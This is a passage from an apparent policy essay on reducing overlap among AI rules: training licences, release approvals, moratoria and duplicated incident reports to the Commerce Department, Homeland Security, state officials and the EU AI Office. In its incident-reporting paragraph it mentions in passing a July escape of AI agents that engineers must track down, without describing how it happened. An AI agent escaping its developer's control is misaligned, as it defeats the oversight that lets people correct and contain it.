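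Other combinations mostly overlap. A license to train a model and a separate approval to release it would rely on many of the same tests, so a developer should be able to submit the results once and update them. A construction moratorium would add little to a well-enforced cap on training, except by limiting the chips available to run models.

Incident reports are the easiest duplication to remove. After an escape like July's, a developer might have to notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours and Homeland Security within 15 days, while also answering state officials. OpenAI also reported the July incident to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. If the developer could send one American form to every agency by the earliest deadline, officials would get the same information and its engineers would have more time to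 find the escaped agents.
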